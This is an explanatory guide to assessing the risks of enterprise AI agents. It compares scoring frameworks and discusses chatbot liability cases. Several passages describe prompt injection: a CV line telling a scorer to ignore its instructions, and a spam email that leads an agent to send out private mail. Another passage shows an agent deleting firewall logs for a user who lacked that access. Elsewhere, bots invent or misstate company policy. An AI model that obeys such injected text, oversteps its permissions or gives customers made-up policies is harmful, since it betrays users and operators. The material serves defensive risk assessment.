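# Assessing the risks of AI agents that talk to customers, read sensitive data or control critical systems

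## What is an AI agent, and what does assessing its risk involve?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and uses tools to carry out a task. It can look up an order, change a delivery address or send a payment itself, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text and leaves any action to the reader. Companies use agents to answer customers, search internal records, write code and process invoices. Some build their agents in-house and others buy them, sometimes as embedded AI, meaning an AI feature or agent that a vendor adds to software the company already uses. In every case, the company that uses the agent is its deployer. To assess the agent's risk, the deployer works out what the agent could do wrong, how likely and how harmful that would be, which safeguards would help, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

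The word "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. Its terms are a reasonable shared vocabulary because version 1.5, from May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

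### The parts of an agent

The model interprets requests and produces plans. Written instructions set out the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier exchanges or from company documents, and tools are the functions the agent uses to reach other systems. Controls restrict what the agent may see and do, and logs record what it did. For IMDA, the parts of an agent also include planning and the protocols that standardize how agents connect to tools and to each other.

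Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's software first assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message, a description of the available tools and anything relevant in memory. The model uses this to produce a plan (find the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund) and then a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the tool is an order lookup and the input is the customer's account number. Ordinary code receives the call, checks that the agent may use that tool, queries the database, and then adds the order record to the prompt as text.

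The model now makes a second call, this time to the refund tool, for $40. A control in the payment code sends any refund above $100 to an employee, so this one goes through automatically. Once the confirmation comes back, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the log records every step.

Mistakes can enter at any point in this chain. As IMDA notes, an agent may call a tool that does not exist, pick the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. The error then affects the next step. For example, one invented inventory figure in a supply chain can lead to orders for far too much stock. The agent's final reply may not reveal the error. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the customer can still receive a plausible message, and a reviewer who reads only the messages will miss the mistake.

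### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything it can technically do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. A tool may work only inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), or reach the company's internal systems or outside services. It may allow reading only, or writing as well. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, clicking and typing as a person would, which gives them a very large action space without specially built tools.

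Autonomy is how far an agent decides its own steps without a person's approval. It depends partly on the agent's instructions, since an agent that must follow a fixed procedure has fewer choices than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on how involved people are, which IMDA divides into four levels.

| Level | What the person does | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee approves the lookup, the refund and the reply |
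| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as payments or database changes, and can take over at any time | An employee approves the refund |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount | An employee would see the refund only if it exceeded $100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit afterwards | An employee may come across the refund in the log |

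An agent's autonomy and its action space vary independently. An agent that searches every file in a company unsupervised, but cannot alter any of them, has high autonomy and a fairly small action space. Another might have a larger action space but less autonomy, because it can modify files and browse the web only with approval at each step. The same agent can also have more autonomy for some actions than for others. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking. By default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for a single session.

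A limit on the action space is usually more reliable than a limit on autonomy. If none of the agent's tools can delete records, the agent cannot delete them, whatever text reaches the model. A limit on autonomy often depends on the model following its instructions or on an employee paying attention, and people who approve a long run of correct actions tend to stop checking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a very low rate may mean that they are approving actions without checking them.

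### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk combines likelihood, the chance that something goes wrong, with impact, the harm if it does. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. If the shop's agent could refund any sum to anyone, a single error might cost thousands of dollars. The $100 threshold reduces the impact of that error but not its likelihood. Checking that the order number belongs to the customer reduces the likelihood. Some risk remains after both measures, because the threshold applies to each refund and the agent could still issue five hundred small ones. IMDA states that some risk always remains and that the organization must decide whether it can tolerate it.

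In a framework for bank examiners issued in November, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) suggests classifying systems by their potential consequences, how much agency people give them and the degree of human oversight. On that view, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

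### Security terms

Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into, say, a field on a web page. Programmers can stop that attack completely by marking the input so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they predict the next piece of text from everything in the prompt, and the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are both just text.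 Filters and training make injection harder, but David C expects some risk to remain and advises against using a language model in a system that cannot tolerate it.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an agent that installs security patches and has write access across company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent uses its own access to delete the logs, which the employee could not have deleted.

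Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. An agent that schedules one manager's meetings should not be able to open everyone's calendar.

A hard control is a limit enforced by ordinary code or permissions outside the model, which the model cannot override. The $100 check in the shop's payment code is a hard control, but an instruction telling the agent never to refund more than $100 is not, because the model may misread it or an injected message may override it. IMDA prefers hard controls for higher-risk actions but accepts that some dangers, such as harmful language, are too varied for fixed rules and need a model to detect them.

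An OAuth token is a stored credential that lets one application act in another without a password. An employee who connects an agent to the company calendar typically creates one by clicking "allow". Anyone who steals the token can use whatever access it grants, and the calendar system will treat the thief's requests as the agent's.

### Why older reviews fall short

Most companies already review software for security, and many also validate their statistical models and check who has access to what. These reviews remain useful, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. But each review relies on an assumption that does not hold for agents.

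Software security reviewers assume that a program will keep behaving as it did during the review. An agent can respond to identical requests with different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text and systems change. Reviewers also look mainly for ways an outsider could get in. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can disclose or destroy information, or make commitments that nobody intended, with no attacker involved. It is then unclear whether the company has had a security incident, bought a defective product or met an inherent limit of the technology.

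Model validation was developed for systems that produce numbers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defines a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A bank can compare a forecast of loan defaults with the defaults that follow. When an agent issues a refund or deletes data, a validator has to ask whether the agent had the authority to do so and whether anyone can undo it. The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The stated reason is that the technology is novel and changing fast, not that validation fails for agents. The OCC's November framework does cover them, but model risk management is only one of its sixteen components, which also include permitted use, human control and operational resilience.

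A one-time access review misses permissions that later expand and existing permissions that become more dangerous as the systems around them change. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name. In a second scenario, a support-ticket agent keeps relying on authorizations it obtained at start-up, when the system should have checked each request.

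### The steps of an assessment

An assessment that allows for these problems has seven steps.

1. List the agents in use, including embedded AI, with the tools, data and permissions of each.
2. Rank them by inherent risk, so that the most consequential get the most attention.
3. Examine how each important agent could fail in its particular use, with and without an attacker, and choose safeguards. One technique, taint tracing, maps the routes by which untrusted data can travel through the system.
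4. Test whether the agent does its task and whether the safeguards hold, before launch and again in operation.
5. Check the law, which may require an assessment, a disclosure to customers or a human decision.
6. Decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and if it is not, narrow the agent's use or drop it.
7. Reassess when something changes. IMDA's triggers include a model update, a modified tool, a new business context, odd behavior and a new legal requirement.

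The order matters because each step depends on the one before it. For example, a company cannot rank an agent it does not know it has. The assessor returns to the third step if a test fails, and the company may have to return to the first when a vendor adds a feature.

### Why three kinds of use need separate examination

The third step is to separately examine talking to customers, reading sensitive data and holding high-risk access (the ability to change accounts, money, permissions or live systems), because they go wrong in different ways and need different safeguards. For example, read-only permissions would prevent a wrongful deletion but not a leak. An agent that talks to customers can mislead them, and it takes in text from strangers all day. One that reads sensitive data can do harm without changing anything. Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) considers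 what an agent may retrieve, combine and retain as well as who may open a file, since old prices, procurement records and emails that reveal little individually may be highly sensitive together. An agent with high-risk access may do damage before anyone reads the log.

Many agents do all three, which is riskier than doing any one alone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers three closely related properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of them in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Its example is an email assistant that opens a spam message containing hidden instructions, gathers the owner's private mail and sends it to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties would stop the attack.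 Meta adds that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that follows it still needs the three examinations.

The kettle agent has all three properties because it reads a stranger's message, opens account records and pays out money. The $100 threshold limits the loss from any one refund but removes none of these properties. The shop could come closer to meeting the rule by restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders and the refund tool to the card used to buy the kettle.

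## How does a company list its agents and rank them by risk?

Many companies have agents they do not know about. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, 82% said their organization had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, though some may have felt confident because they had just found the unknown ones. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even if the true rate were half as high, a list of approved projects would often be incomplete.

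The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51%), custom tools and assistants on language-model platforms (47%), bought software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows developers had made for themselves (40%). A company therefore has to search both its own systems and its purchasing records, and search separately for embedded AI. Few companies keep this list current. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, run with the identity company Strata, only 21% of organizations had a real-time registry of their agents.

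### What an inventory entry holds

An inventory entry should record what an agent can access and who can interact with it. In *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating company agents, Sure (2026) says a company should define an agent's boundary before testing it. The boundary covers the agent's supported and prohibited tasks, its data and tools, its users, its business owner, the systems it depends on and its risk class.

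A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that handles 50,000 conversations a month. The agent reads orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and changes the email address on a customer's account. Its entry in the company's list might look like this.

| Field | What to record | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent and can switch it off | The head of customer support |
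| Purpose | What the agent should do, and what it must not do | Order questions, small refunds and email changes; no advice on product safety |
| Identity | The account and credentials it uses, and for whom it acts | Its own service account, acting for the logged-in customer |
| Tools | Every function it can call | Order lookup, refund, email change, help-page search |
| Permissions | What it can read and write in each system, with any limits set in code | Reads order records; writes refunds up to $200; writes the email field on customer accounts |
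| Data | The most sensitive data within its reach | Names, addresses, order histories |
| Who can send it text | Everyone whose words can enter the prompt, directly or through a file, email or web page | Any customer who opens the chat, and anyone who writes a delivery note on an order |
| Vendor | Who supplies the model, the platform and the tools, and how much the company can see of each | An outside company supplies the model; the retailer built the rest |
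| Reassessment | The changes that reopen the entry, and a latest date | A new model version, a new tool, a higher refund limit or a launch in another country; otherwise after twelve months |

Tools and permissions need separate rows in the inventory because a tool's name shows little about what an agent can access with it. If the inventory recorded only "calendar", an agent that can open everyone's calendar would look the same as a properly restricted one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

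The identity row matters most after something has gone wrong. If several agents share one key, investigators cannot tell from the log which of them acted, and anyone who steals the key can impersonate them all. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that is issued and tracked by a central system and linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The record should also show whether the agent was acting on its own behalf or for a particular user. An agent acting for a user should generally have no more access than that user. In the Strata survey, only 28% of companies could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

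"Who can send it text" is the field that a conventional software inventory is most likely to lack, and it is needed because prompt injection arrives in text the agent reads. For the retailer, this row includes customers and also gift senders, who are easy to miss. The order lookup brings delivery notes into the prompt, and the sender of a gift may have written one. Filling in this row carefully is the first step in taint tracing.

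The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) calls for rescoring when a contract is renewed or a new integration is added. This only works if someone notices the event and tells the assessor, so the entry should also include a date for the next reassessment. The *AI Risk Assessment Template*, part of a governance framework for financial firms, sets a yearly reassessment and a quarterly check on whether safeguards work.

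Someone must also close the entry when the agent is no longer needed. An unused agent can still hold valid credentials, and only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

Once the entries are complete, the company has to decide which agents to examine first. IMDA sorts the risk factors into those that affect impact and those that affect likelihood.

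Five factors affect impact. The first is how the agent is used, which determines how much error is tolerable and how many business processes depend on it. An agent that executes financial transactions must be more accurate than one that summarizes internal meetings. Access to sensitive data also raises the impact, especially if the agent has persistent memory and can carry that data between sessions. Access to external systems raises it too, because the agent can leak data to third parties or overwhelm their services with requests. Impact also grows with the range of actions the agent can take. Finally, impact is higher when actions are hard to reverse. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't recall an email sent to an outside party, and a contract or sale creates obligations that remain after someone corrects the record.

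The likelihood of harm depends first on autonomy, because an agent that chooses every step is less predictable than one that follows a procedure. Complex tasks also make an agent less predictable. Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders, for example, is harder than pulling action points out of a transcript. An agent that reads the open web is more exposed to prompt injection than one that reads a knowledge base maintained by trusted colleagues. An agent that an outside party provides or operates is harder to inspect and control. Several agents that hand work to one another can behave in ways that nobody would predict from any one of them.

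The retailer's agent has a fairly simple task and few tools, which lowers the risk, but it writes to customer accounts and takes in text from strangers, which raises it. IMDA supplies no weights or scores, so two assessors could agree about every factor and still rank the retailer's agents differently. It asks companies to weigh the risk against the benefit, and it accepts that fixed software would do some of these jobs better than an agent. The retailer could, for instance, handle email changes through an ordinary account page.

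### How ARC scores an agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns similar factors into a scoring sheet. The assessor first records the agent's name, industry and region and chooses one of seven types: autonomous agent, coding assistant, decision support system, physical agent, knowledge assistant, tool-using agent or transaction agent. The assessor then uses a checklist to establish how far the system counts as an agent, with questions such as whether it pursues a goal and has a defined stopping point. The checklist does not affect the final tier.

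The company then assigns each agent one of five autonomy levels. At level 1 a person directs every action, and at level 5 a person can only monitor the agent. Four of the levels resemble IMDA's levels of human involvement. At level 3, which IMDA's levels lack, the agent leads but consults the person for expertise and preferences. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. The retailer's agent is at level 4 if it passes refunds above $200 to an employee and otherwise works alone.

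The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column holds the scores for the retailer's agent.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One specific task | A whole function or domain | The whole enterprise | 1 |
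| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps, where one error can cause others | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or modifies content | Executes full transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems or several domains | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 |
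| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Limited combination | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it | 2 |
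| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes | 2 |

The 12 scores add up to 25, for an average of 2.08. Three factors score 3: action authority, because the agent completes refunds itself; blast radius, because the agent faces the public; and data sensitivity, because privacy law covers the names and addresses in the orders. An assessor could dispute some of the other scores. Reversibility, for example, scores 2 because the retailer can restore an old email address but may not recover a mistaken refund.

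Liu and colleagues use the scores to sort agents into three tiers. An agent is low risk (Tier 1) if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium risk (Tier 2) if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is high risk (Tier 3) if any score is 3 or its autonomy is at level 5. A group of agents that work together takes the tier of its riskiest member. The retailer's agent is high risk because it has three scores of 3.

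An agent's risk tier determines how much the company needs to do to manage it. Low-risk agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. For medium-risk agents, Liu and colleagues add limits on the model's behavior, a kill switch (a way to shut the agent off at once) and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need board approval.

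Before scoring its agents, a company has to decide how to treat existing safeguards. Inherent risk is supposed to exclude them, but an agent scores lower on autonomy if a person approves each action, and lower on data egress if its outputs are constrained. It makes sense to lower scores only for hard controls, such as the $200 cap in the retailer's payment code, and not for anything written in the prompt.

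### Why ARC's average never decides a tier

Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average cannot help to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, although they say it does. If all twelve scores are 1, the average is 1, which is below 1.5. If a single score rises to 2, the agent is already medium risk, although its average is only 1.08. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which will already have settled the tier, so an assessor could skip the average and use the highest score.

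The autonomy level has only slightly more influence. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to raise an agent that is "borderline" between low and medium, but an agent is low-risk only if all twelve of its scores are 1, and it is hard to see how such an agent could be borderline. Level 5 can make a difference. If a person monitors an agent and could in theory stop it, an assessor might give it a 2 for autonomy but still place it at level 5, which would move it to the top tier.

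Rating agents by the highest of twelve scores puts most of them in the higher risk levels. When all twelve dimensions apply, there are 531,441 possible sets of scores. One is low risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345, more than 99%, are high. Real agents will not be spread evenly across those combinations, but the seven profiles that Liu and colleagues use as illustrations show the same tendency, with four rated high risk, three medium and none low. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code to a programmer is medium risk, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

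A retailer's public FAQ bot answers questions about opening hours and delivery times from the retailer's published help pages. It changes nothing and sees no customer records. Its blast radius is 3 because it faces the public, and its persistence is 2 because it remembers the conversation while the window is open. The other ten scores are 1, for a total of 15 and an average of 1.25. The FAQ bot is in Tier 3, the same tier as the agent that can pay out money and change account emails.

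Liu and colleagues avoid this outcome in their own examples, but only by departing from their rubric. Their profile of a knowledge assistant, which explicitly includes customer-facing FAQ agents, has a blast radius of 1 and ends up in Tier 2. Their transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises, even though it executes purchases, payments and claims. Applied as written, the rubric would put both agents in the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and in these examples the subjectivity is enough to change an agent's tier.

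There is a good argument for the strict rule all the same, which is that averaging hides a severe risk among harmless ones. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a decision support system that handles regulated data, such as patient records. It scores 17 in total and 1.42 on average, so a simple average would leave it below the 1.5 line. The *AI Risk Assessment Template* shows the same problem in a form that firms might really use. The assessor rates five categories from 1 to 3 and takes a weighted average, with 25% each for data and regulatory risk, 20% each for operational and security risk, and 10% for reputational risk. Anything from 1.0 to 1.5 is low. An agent that scores 3 for data and 1 for everything else gets

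0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5,

and so it is low risk despite handling customers' financial records. In fact no single 3, in any of the five categories, is enough to lift an agent out of the low band. The template does contain a partial remedy, since an agent that handles regulated data or faces customers cannot use the shortened one-page assessment, whatever its score.

Liu and colleagues also answer the complaint that their rule discourages useful but risky tools. They give the example of the consultation transcription software that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They argue that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products built without regard for governance will not survive stricter laws. The argument about early warning is persuasive, but the prediction about laws is uncertain and does not help a company decide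 which of its agents to review first.

The main drawback of the strict rule is that it does not rank agents within the top tier. If thirty of a company's forty agents are in Tier 3, the company cannot tell which of the thirty are riskiest. The average can help here, although Liu and colleagues do not use it this way. Sorting Tier 3 by average would put the retailer's support agent (2.08) well ahead of the FAQ bot (1.25), which is plainly right. The sort is still crude because the scores are ordinal. A 3 is worse than a 2 and a 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody has established that the steps are equal or that a step in persistence matters as much as a step in data sensitivity. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes a statistical caveat about this in its own scoring system for agents. The illustrative tool-using agent in ARC also averages 2.08, but its 3s are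 for system reach and data egress, so its tie with the retailer's agent does not mean that the two are equally dangerous.

ARC also has no dimension for who can send the agent text. Two agents with the same tools, data and memory get the same score even if one reads only what colleagues write and the other reads email from anyone. ARC does rate public-facing agents high on blast radius, but that measures how far harm could spread. Meta's rule treats untrusted input as one of three ingredients of an attack, so this is a serious gap for the kind of agent ARC is supposed to identify. Assessors using ARC should add the inventory's "who can send it text" field and move agents exposed to untrusted text up the queue.

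There is also no evidence yet that the tiers predict anything. Liu and colleagues cite real incidents to explain why companies need a framework, but the agents they score are hypothetical. They do not check whether Tier 3 agents have caused more harm than Tier 2 agents, or whether different assessors would give the same scores. For now, ARC is best treated as a careful checklist with a cautious rule.

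### Multiplying scores, or describing tiers in words

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses four dimensions and multiplies them:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact.

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval, and permission is what it can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact, or impact radius, is the greatest plausible harm from a single failure. The framework leaves out likelihood on the grounds that threats keep changing while the worst consequence of a failure stays much the same.

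On a scale of 1 to 3, the retailer's agent might score 2 for criticality, autonomy and impact, and 3 for permission. Criticality is 2 because employees could take over the chat, and permission is 3 because the agent writes to live customer accounts. Multiplying the four scores gives 24 out of a possible 81. If the retailer took away the email tool, permission might fall to 2 and the product to 16, a third less. Multiplying is attractive because the score falls when a company narrows an agent's permissions, whereas under ARC the agent would stay in Tier 3 with or without the email tool. The product can also take fifteen different values, so a company can rank its agents much more finely than with three tiers.

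Multiplying the scores can hide a severe risk even more than averaging them does. An agent with a 3 for impact and 1s elsewhere scores 3, while an agent with four 2s scores 16. The Cloud Security Alliance partly avoids this problem by defining impact in light of the autonomy and permissions the company has granted, so an agent with very little of either should rarely get a 3 for impact. But autonomy and permissions then count twice, once as their own scores and once through impact, so the product exaggerates them. The Alliance advises keeping the four separate scores along with the total, because two systems with the same total can carry very different risks.

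The published numbers are also inconsistent. The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring table runs from 1 to 3. In the main example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The stated total is 48, but those scores multiply to 54, and no four scores in the table's range multiply to 48. The web edition gives no cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. A company that adopts the formula will have to choose a scale and cut-offs, and should write them down before it scores its first agent so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favorite project.

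The framework assigns tiers only by example. One medium-risk example is an online shop's support chat that answers customers and issues refunds under preset rules. It is rated medium on the grounds that a mistake might cost money or upset a customer, but the company can put it right. This chat is almost identical to the retailer's agent, which is high risk under ARC.

*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance for its own departments, defines three risk tiers in words rather than by calculation. It requires departments to classify an agent before deployment and update the classification whenever the agent's capabilities change. Low-risk systems search, retrieve and summarize low-risk data for internal readers. Moderate-risk systems work with internal business data, inform internal decisions and make limited use of tools within defined workflows. High-risk systems make tool calls that affect sensitive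 data, work across the university's main records without human oversight, or take actions that are hard to reverse. These systems need human oversight, a data risk assessment, a yearly review and a tested kill switch.

Each description applies to systems with "any of the following" properties, so an agent can fit more than one tier, and the only safe choice is the highest that fits. For example, Stanford lists customer service chatbots as moderate risk, but the retailer's agent also changes account records, and the high-risk examples include a customer onboarding agent. An assessor who matched the retailer's agent to the nearest example by name would rate it only moderate.

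Stanford also classifies agents by whom they serve, which covers some of what ARC leaves out. An individual agent works under one person's credentials, and the main danger is that data leaves the university. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, so the main danger is that it uses them to repeat a mistake many times. An external-facing agent creates legal and reputational risks, and Stanford requires it to disclose that it is AI. The retailer's agent has the privileges of an internal workflow agent and the audience of an external-facing one.

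The same agent is therefore high risk under ARC, medium under the Cloud Security Alliance's examples and either moderate or high at Stanford. A buyer can't interpret a vendor's "medium risk" label without knowing which scale the vendor used. Within one company, using one framework for every agent probably matters more than which framework it chooses, since the ranking is meant to compare that company's agents with each other.

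### Ranking actions instead of agents

All these methods give one grade to a whole agent, although most agents do some things that are harmless and a few that are not. IMDA describes in a case study how Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, ranked the actions instead. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

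About 60% of tickets fall into the lowest tier, which includes password resets, access requests and questions about status. The agent proposes a solution, the requesting employee confirms it or objects, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, are moderately severe and only partly reversible. For these, the agent checks the logs, finds the probable cause and writes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it takes effect. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which are production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

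This arrangement has an advantage over a single grade. Under ARC, an agent that could do all of this would be high risk, so the password resets would be treated as strictly as the production deployments. Dayos could automate most of the work and withhold the dangerous part entirely. Dayos also asked whether oversight was feasible, which matters because an approval step does little to reduce risk if nobody has time for it.

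Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rate. The percentages are shares of tickets, and the 10% may hold most of the risk. Some of the sorting is also questionable. A password reset is easy to repeat, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company cannot undo what the impostor reads before the password is reset again. The impostor is also the one who confirms the agent's proposal. And "access requests" are in the lowest tier while "permission modifications" are in the highest, though the two seem to overlap.

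The retailer can use the same three questions on its support agent.

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Feasibility of checking each one | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an order's status | Low for a wrong date; higher if the agent reveals a stranger's order | The agent can correct a date but cannot take back a disclosure | Poor, because of the volume | Automate for the logged-in customer's own orders; audit a sample |
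| Refunding up to $200 | Low for each refund | Partial | Possible for unusual cases | Automate ordinary refunds; send repeated ones to an employee |
| Changing an account's email address | High, because whoever controls the address may be able to take over the account | Limited | Good, if requests are rare | Require an employee's approval, or leave it to the account page |

Feasibility should have its own column because checking conversations can take so much work. At two minutes each, checking all 50,000 conversations would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, the work of about ten full-time employees. If one conversation in a hundred involves an email change, checking only those would take about 17 hours.

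Ranking by action can also miss risks, because it considers each action separately. An agent that can change a customer's email address and send order details to the address on file can give a stranger that customer's purchase history through two steps that each look routine. Volume also matters, because an agent that wrongly paid $200 in every conversation would lose the retailer $10 million in a month. The retailer needs a grade for the whole agent to decide how early and how thoroughly to examine it, and a grade for each action to decide what the agent may do on its own. Neither grade measures the expected loss, which also requires an estimate of how often mistakes happen.

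## What can go wrong when an agent talks to customers?

An agent can do harm through what it writes to customers, even if it has no tools. In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device, a policy the bot had made up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the news had spread on Reddit and Hacker News by the time co-founder Michael Truell wrote that Cursor had "no such policy". Customers could not have spotted the error, because an invented policy reads like a real one.

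Cursor's real terms were more generous than the invented ones, so the company could fix the mistake by confirming the real terms. Such mistakes are harder to fix when a chatbot offers more than the company does.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel.

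Moffatt booked two one-way flights, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, after an employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction within a week, and months of emails followed. Air Canada refused the refund even after its representative conceded in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

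Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

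Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Because Moffatt was a customer, Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Rivers found that it had not done so. The airline pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one part of a website against another. Rivers did not discuss how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

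The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its tickets, but never produced the relevant part, so this defense failed for lack of evidence. Rivers worked out what Moffatt would have paid at the bereavement rate, with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference, C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and charges in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two errors in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

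### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling applies only to this one dispute, as Meghan Higgins, a lawyer, notes in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*. As far as the decision shows, neither side had a lawyer; Moffatt was self-represented and an employee appeared for the airline. A company that produced clear contract terms might do better. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* also raises the possibility that the chatbot did not use AI and was an older, rule-based program with an outdated script. This uncertainty makes the case poor evidence about language models but hardly weakens the point about liability, because Rivers's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer.

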